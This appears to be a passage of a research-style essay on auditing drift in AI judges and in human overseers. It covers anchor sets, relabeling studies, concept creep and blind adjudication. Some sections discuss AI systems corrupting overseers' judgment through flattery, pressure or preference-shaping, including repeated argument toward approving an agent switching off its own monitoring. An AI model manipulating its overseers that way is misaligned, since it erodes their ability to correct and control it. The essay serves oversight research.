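Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 scorings before a new judge takes over. They would first check whether the scores have collapsed onto a few values and, if so, reject the judge. If the order of the items has instead changed more than it does when one version of the judge scores them twice, they would rescore the old items. If only the average has moved, they would adjust the scale.

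Tracking only agreement with human scores would give less information than measuring how the judge's own scores change. Across five version changes in Sunkavalli's study, rescoring the same 20 essays and testing the average difference reliably detected four. The fifth, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays to detect. A test based on agreement with human scores caught the largest shift 77% of the time with 20 essays, but it could not show the direction or size of the change.

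### Changes that a fixed set cannot show

The judge can also stay the same while the cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a growing disagreement between a fixed judge and the human policy it is meant to apply, as users bring new kinds of cases or the policy changes. A fixed anchor set will not reveal this drift.

Li describes a related problem with old labels. If people come to mean something different by "helpful", the gap on the anchors still measures the judge's distance from the old meaning, so a judge updated to the new meaning will set off the alarm. Li suggests having people relabel the anchors periodically, but this restarts the comparison. If the relabelers have shifted in the same direction as the judge, the new labels will hide the shift.

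Li's test also pools the anchors across topics. If a tenth of them concern computer code and the judge starts to score those 0.3 lower, the overall average falls by only 0.03. That is less than half the largest shift in the Gemini replacement, which took 200 anchors to detect reliably. Separate tests for each topic would show the change more clearly, but each would have fewer anchors.

### When the baseline is the overseer's own verdicts

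Li's method compares a model's scores with labels from people, so the starting gap already includes ordinary disagreement between the model and those people. If the baseline is instead a human overseer's own first verdicts, the gap starts at zero by definition.

Any inconsistency then looks like drift. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the unchanged judge matched their own first verdicts only 82.4% of the time on a second reading. This would appear as a 17.6-percentage-point fall from the baseline, nearly three times the fall for the judge who corrected 40 labels and made 20 new mistakes.

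The net number of flags is a safer measure, but chance still affects the first reading. With 200 anchors in the same mix, the number of flags from a judge whose standards hadn't changed would have a standard deviation of about four. If that judge happened to flag four too many at the first reading, they would, on average, seem two percentage points more lenient at every later one.

School assessments use a better baseline. For NAEP, NCES expects new raters to agree with the old scores about as often as the earlier year's raters agreed with each other, within 8 percent for two- and three-point questions and within 10 percent for questions worth four to six. For a complex six-point writing question, 60% agreement between raters is acceptable, so new raters who match only 60% of the old scores may not have drifted.

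For a single overseer, the equivalent is a second reading at the start, as in the example of 1,000 cases. Second readings are easier to get from a model, because an auditor can have it score the anchors many times in a day and it won't remember its earlier answers unless someone puts them in its prompt. People may recognize items they have seen, and each extra reading takes their time. In each of Li's streams, the judge rescored anchors 240 times from a set of 200, so some must have come up more than once, which a person might have noticed.

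An auditor who forgot to collect a second reading from a model can go back to the old version, as long as it is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge partway through the study when its provider restricted it. An auditor can't go back to an earlier version of a person. If the overseer has already spent a year working with an AI assistant, a second reading will mix ordinary inconsistency with any change in their judgment during that year.

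## Whether departure from old verdicts shows corrupted judgment

Suppose an overseer judged a fixed set of items before starting to work with an AI system, then judged them again a year later. The auditor knows from a second early reading how much the verdicts waver, and they have shifted by more than that. It is tempting to conclude that the overseer's judgment is corrupted, meaning that the AI system's outputs have changed their standards through flattery, pressure or sheer repetition instead of good reasons. That conclusion needs four premises:

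1. The later verdict answers the same question as the earlier one.
2. The earlier verdict was the overseer's settled view.
3. The earlier verdict was right, or has authority over the later one.
4. Nothing but corruption explains the departure.

If all four hold, the size of the departure measures the corruption. Relabeling studies are relevant to each of the four because they show how much verdicts change when nobody is trying to corrupt anyone. But none of the studies tested people who had spent months overseeing an AI system, so applying their results to such overseers is an inference.

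### Whether the question stayed the same

When researchers renamed one ImageNet class, 41 of 50 verdicts reversed, although nobody had changed their mind about any photograph. Auditors can prevent most such reversals by storing and reusing the exact wording, definitions, answer options and screen layout.

The words in annotation instructions can change meaning even when the instructions stay the same. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that widespread AI changes the concepts in which people express their values. On this view, "helpful" means something different in a world full of AI-written misinformation than it did before. An annotator asked "is this reply helpful?" in both periods would therefore be answering two different questions.

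An auditor could ask the overseer to judge each item twice, first under the stored definition, with stored examples of how to apply it, and then by their own current standard. If only the second set of verdicts differs from the old verdicts, the overseer has adopted a new concept but can still apply the old one. If both sets differ, a new concept is a less likely explanation. This assumes that people can set their current standard aside when asked, which may be hard.

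### Whether the earlier verdict was settled

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how settled moral verdicts are. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight features, including the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' positions so that participants would not recognize the repeats.

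The 404 people who finished at least three sessions over up to two weeks departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient.

These rates understate how often two single verdicts would differ. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will contradict themselves in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases when asked twice.

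Repeated readings reduce the problem, because a single overseer's most common answer, like a panel's majority, is steadier than any one answer. Suppose an overseer chooses one of two verdicts 75% of the time. Two single readings match 62.5% of the time. The most common answer from five readings is the favored verdict about 90% of the time, so the most common answers from two sets of five match about 81% of the time. The readings should fall on different days.

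But repetition can't produce a settled view where none exists, and it can change the view it is supposed to measure. In two groups that made up about half of Keswani and colleagues' participants, people tended to simplify their decisions over the sessions, giving more weight to whatever mattered most to them. The researchers suggest that people may have become tired and taken shortcuts, or may have been working out what they thought. In the second case, the later verdicts are the settled ones, and an audit that used the first session as its baseline would mistake forming a view for departing from one. Auditors can start the baseline after some practice rounds, as long as the overseer hasn't yet begun working with the AI system.

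### Whether the earlier verdict was right

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had new annotators judge whether a picture makes a sentence true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Their majority answers matched 83% of the dataset's original contradiction labels, 71% of the neutral labels and 69% of the entailment labels. Most of the entailment labels that changed became neutral, and switches between entailment and contradiction were rare. An overseer who reproduced the original labels would therefore disagree with the new majority on up to about three in ten items, depending on the label.

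A judge can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, both now dated, score 300 answers written by GPT-2, an early language model. Each model scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people also scored the answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
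| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Comparing each model judge's scores with its own earlier ones would show almost no discrepancies and would make the less accurate judge look more reliable. The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, more strongly than either's did with human scores, so using one judge to check the other would also have given false reassurance.

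Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the gap, because their scores had an unusually high average correlation of 0.967, perhaps because many answers from such a weak model were plainly bad. The study covers only two small judges, so it cannot show how accurate stronger ones are. But for any judge, matching a baseline shows only consistency, and testing whether its verdicts are correct requires comparing them with something other than its own past verdicts.

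### Why an earlier verdict can have authority anyway

An early verdict can be useful even if it is wrong. It predates the influence the auditor is worried about, so the AI system did not cause any mistakes in the verdict. Constant mistakes also cancel out when the auditor measures only change, as in Li's anchor method.

Later verdicts lack this protection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfying people's expressed preferences does not show whether a system respects those people or gains their approval by shaping what they want. If an overseer now approves of everything an AI system does, either could be the reason.

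Giving the earlier verdict final authority causes a different problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate it with an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, but once he has, he becomes a believer and wants more. The researchers compare several ways of deciding whose wishes count:

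- **Bob's wishes at each moment.** The first exposure counts as a loss of 100 and each later one as a gain of 100. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, it does best by converting him.
- **Bob's final wishes.** Converting him is the best choice even over a single step, because only the convert's opinion counts.
- **Bob's initial wishes.** The system never shows him the material. But if Bob starts out as a believer, the same rule makes the system keep him one, and pull him back if he happens to leave.

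Carroll and colleagues call that last result lock-in. In an audit, it would mean that an overseer who began with a bad standard and later corrected it would look corrupted. Periodically asking the overseer again may not help, because someone who is locked in may reaffirm the view.

They also show that the same mathematical structure, with a different story around it, can describe a case where the influence seems desirable. Similarly, a table of old and new verdicts shows that a person changed standards but not how the change came about, and which standard deserves authority depends on how it came about.

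Another possible baseline is how the person would have judged without the AI system. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from that natural course. An auditor can't observe this baseline for one person but could estimate it with a comparison group. Suppose overseers are randomly assigned to work with or without an AI system. Those with it flag 32% of a fixed set of items at first and 27% a year later, while those without it go from 32% to 30%. Two points of the five-point drop would then have happened anyway, and the AI system would account for the other three.

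Even those three points might be an improvement. Carroll and colleagues warn that holding people to their natural course gives up the chance for AI to improve their judgment. They compare eight standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The strictest accepts only policies that all of a person's possible selves would prefer to having no AI system, which in some cases rules out doing anything.

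Because the earlier verdict came before the influence, an auditor has grounds to investigate a later departure from it, but not to conclude from the departure alone that the overseer is corrupted.

### What else changes a verdict

Chew and colleagues give a simple way to list the possible explanations. They write the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

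where $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, $\beta_j$ is the error that comes from the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's lasting tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary noise, such as distraction. When the same person labels the same item twice, the first three terms cancel:

$$Y_{ij2} - Y_{ij1} = \sigma_{ij2} - \sigma_{ij1}$$

In this model, a changed verdict can only be noise, because the annotator's tendency is fixed. An audit for corruption has to let that tendency, $\rho_i$, change over time, which adds $\rho_{i2} - \rho_{i1}$ to the right-hand side. For value-laden tasks such as judging hate speech, Chew and colleagues also allow the true label to differ between annotators. A lasting change in verdicts could then mean that the annotator's own true answer has changed, without anything having gone wrong. Corrupted judgment would produce the same verdicts, so whether the change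 counts as an error depends on whether the auditor believes the question has one answer for everyone.

Learning produces lasting changes too, and they can all go in one direction. An annotator who learns what the hashtag "repealthe8th" stands for will reverse their verdicts on a group of posts. A test for a net shift will detect this, even though the new verdicts are all better.

Standards can also move without anyone arguing for a change. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to act as members of an ethics board and decide on 240 research proposals, ranging from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for one group. By the end, that group rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, while a group whose mix stayed the same showed no such change.

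The same thing happened when people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue, even when the researchers told them to be consistent or offered to pay them for it. That makes it doubtful that overseers can apply an old definition on request. When the researchers made blue dots more common, the effect reversed and people called fewer dots blue.

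An overseer could therefore become stricter about doubtful outputs simply because the AI system now produces fewer bad ones. If the dot results are a guide, an overseer who sees many bad outputs could become more lenient. An auditor would want to know about either shift, but the remedy is to restore the earlier mix of cases, not to look for manipulation.

The size and direction of the effect are uncertain, so an auditor can't subtract a standard correction. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern when 138 students judged whether statements described a mental illness, but the effect was small and the study had only a 65% chance of detecting it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that rare targets typically have the opposite effect, making people slower to report one,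 and that feedback after each answer can determine which way people's judgments shift.

The best protection is to present the baseline items in a separate session with the same mix each time. This conflicts with another safeguard, hiding repeated items in the overseer's ordinary work so that they don't recognize a test. The overseer would judge hidden items against whatever mix they see that week.

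### The nearest evidence on exposed judges

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much AI suggestions change people's labels while the suggestions are on the screen. Crowd workers labeled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines, choosing among 20 themes, with five people per excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

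The labels chosen by a majority of workers included 40% of GPT-4's picks when workers saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the labels appeared. The number of excerpts with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19.

The measures that managers of annotation projects usually watch would not have revealed this change. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and failed comprehension checks about as often as workers who did not. Agreement also rose. All five workers chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when those labels were highlighted, compared with 8% without suggestions. Only the comparison with unassisted verdicts exposed the change, which is a good reason to keep an unassisted baseline.

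The experiment does not show corrupted judgment. Different people worked in each condition, and nobody judged the excerpts again after the suggestions were removed, so the workers' own standards may not have changed. It is also unclear whether the assisted labels were worse, because the task had no answer key and unassisted workers agreed with one another only to a low or medium degree. To find out whether the influence lasts, researchers would have to measure one group's verdicts, have some members work with suggestions for months, and then test everyone without help.

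### Reasons and a blind adjudicator

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists five ways in which preferences change: adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition. It discusses a proposal to aim for what a person would want if better informed. This deals with learning, because a verdict that changes in response to true information counts as an improvement. It does not settle what to do when a well-informed person comes to value different things.

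Verdicts alone rarely show which of these has happened. Keswani and colleagues had up to five sessions of choices from each participant and still found it difficult to say why an individual had changed. They conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. VariErr's annotators wrote a reason for every label, and an overseer could do the same for every baseline item. Reasons can also reveal changes that verdicts don't show, because people can give the same label for different reasons (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026, *Fine-Grained Perspectives*).

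A good reason for changing a verdict points to something another person can check, such as the meaning of a hashtag or a rule the overseer had overlooked. But people can think of a reason after reaching a verdict, and an overseer who has worked with an AI assistant for a year may have learned well-worded reasons from it, so someone else has to assess the overseer's reasons.

For each item on which the verdict changed, an adjudicator could see both verdicts and their reasons in random order, without dates, and choose the verdict that better fits the stored instructions. If the overseer has not changed, the early and late verdicts are interchangeable, so the adjudicator should prefer the late one about half the time. A clear majority for the late verdicts would suggest that the overseer has learned, and a clear majority for the early ones would suggest that the overseer's judgment has got worse.

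This works only where one answer is better. In the earlier example, a judge with 1,000 cases went from flagging 50% of borderline cases to 40%, which produced 176 reversals. On the clear cases, the late verdict is right in 38 of the 76 reversals. The borderline cases have no right answer, and an adjudicator who is equally likely to choose either verdict will side with the late one in 50 of 100. The adjudicator therefore sides with the late verdict in 88 of 176 reversals, exactly half, and would not notice that the judge had become more lenient.

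An adjudicator who flagged every borderline case would favor the late verdict 78 times instead of 88. Chance moves this count by about seven in a typical audit, so even a strict adjudicator would probably miss the shift. Blind adjudication can distinguish better work from worse, but detecting a change of values on contested cases requires another method.

The adjudicator may also have absorbed the same influence as the overseer, so the role should go to someone who has not worked with the AI system. Another check would be to give two groups of overseers different assistants. The groups' verdicts should converge if both are learning, but drift toward their own assistant's habits if they are imitating it. Researchers have yet to try either design on long-term overseers.

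### What a baseline should record

How to build the baseline depends on why labels vary, and researchers give three kinds of advice.

| View of varying labels | Advice | Cost for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Error: most variation is mistakes around one right answer | Correct the baseline | Overwriting a label erases what the overseer first thought |
| Variation: people have valid reasons to differ | Store the whole distribution of answers | Each item needs many readings |
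| Measurement: labels mix real views with noise | Drop items on which people hold no settled view | The set loses contested items |

Correcting clear mistakes in the baseline, such as a city labeled as a person, makes sense. But people who have not worked with the AI system should make the corrections, ideally before the overseer starts, so that the corrections don't hide a shift in the overseer's judgment.

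*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) urges researchers to publish every annotator's label, not only the majority label, along with details such as who gave it, how long it took and, where possible, the reason. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) cautions that the variation among these labels includes errors as well as valid differences. These errors matter less in an audit if they occur at the same rate in both rounds of annotation. Publishing every label also reveals changes in individual votes that leave the majority label the same.

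Asking the overseer twice and discarding every item on which the answers differ is an unreliable way to remove items without a settled view. If the overseer leans 75 to 25 on an item, the item has a 37.5% chance of being discarded even though the overseer has a real preference. If the overseer is guessing, the item has a 50% chance of staying in. On the 75–25 items that pass, a third reading will still differ from the first two 30% of the time. An auditor using this filter therefore needs another early reading, taken after the filtering, to know how many departures to expect.

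These approaches conflict less if auditors store everything and make their choices during the analysis. Merged or overwritten labels usually cannot be recovered. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a well-known dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its creator put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, which was safer for people who might eat them, but nobody recorded which ones they were.

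Detailed answers are less stable than broad ones, so auditors should report both. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes an annotator who labeled 232 camera frames in May 2025 and again in August, and changed 54% of the exact labels. Of the 161 frames that received a visibility rating both times, 89% stayed on the same side of the line between good and poor. A baseline that recorded only "good" or "poor" would be much steadier, but it would miss any drift that did not cross that line. Auditors can compute the broad labels from the detailed ones.

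The record should also include whether the overseer had AI help when making the baseline. Shvets cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models for a writing task. The human reader of the Sumerian myths was much more consistent about segment boundaries than about labels, so Shvets suggests that a supposedly human annotation with equally consistent labels and boundaries may have come from a model. This evidence is tentative because there was only one human reader, and on one myth Gemini's gap in consistency between boundaries and labels was as large as the human's. Still, auditors who look only for departures from the baseline would miss an overseer who matches it too well because a model is supplying the answers.

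### Unanimous or contested cases

An auditor who wants a stable baseline could keep only the items on which all the annotators agreed. Later departures from those labels would be rare and easy to interpret, and an adjudicator could usually say which verdict was right. Five matching votes don't guarantee that an item is clear, but with more votes or repeated readings, the auditor can be fairly sure.

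The drawback of checking only clear cases is that a change in values may not show up on them until it is large. In the example of the 1,000 cases, the judge's standards changed only on the borderline ones, so an auditor who had kept only the clear cases would have measured no shift. The ethics board in Levari and colleagues' study likewise changed its verdicts on ambiguous proposals.

Verdicts on contested items can change for almost any reason, including the mix of cases, an annotator being stricter that day and gaps in the definitions, and nobody can say which verdict is right. Plank notes that some researchers remove items with low agreement from training data, and that this wastes data and can make models worse. An audit that removes contested items becomes less sensitive to corrupted judgment, but one that relies only on them will often raise false alarms.

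A baseline can include both contested and clear items if the auditor analyzes them separately. A net shift on the contested items would be an early reason to look for causes, starting with the mix of cases and the comparison group. A rise in departures from the old verdicts on the clear items would be much more serious, because there are fewer innocent explanations and an adjudicator can check each departure.

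The claim that corrupted judgment would show first on contested cases is an inference from people whose standards changed for other reasons. An AI system that kept arguing for one exception might change an overseer's verdict on a clear case, such as whether an agent may switch off its own monitoring, without changing their verdicts on ordinary borderline cases. The clear items should therefore include several from each area where a wrong approval would do the most harm, even if every overseer gets them right at the start.
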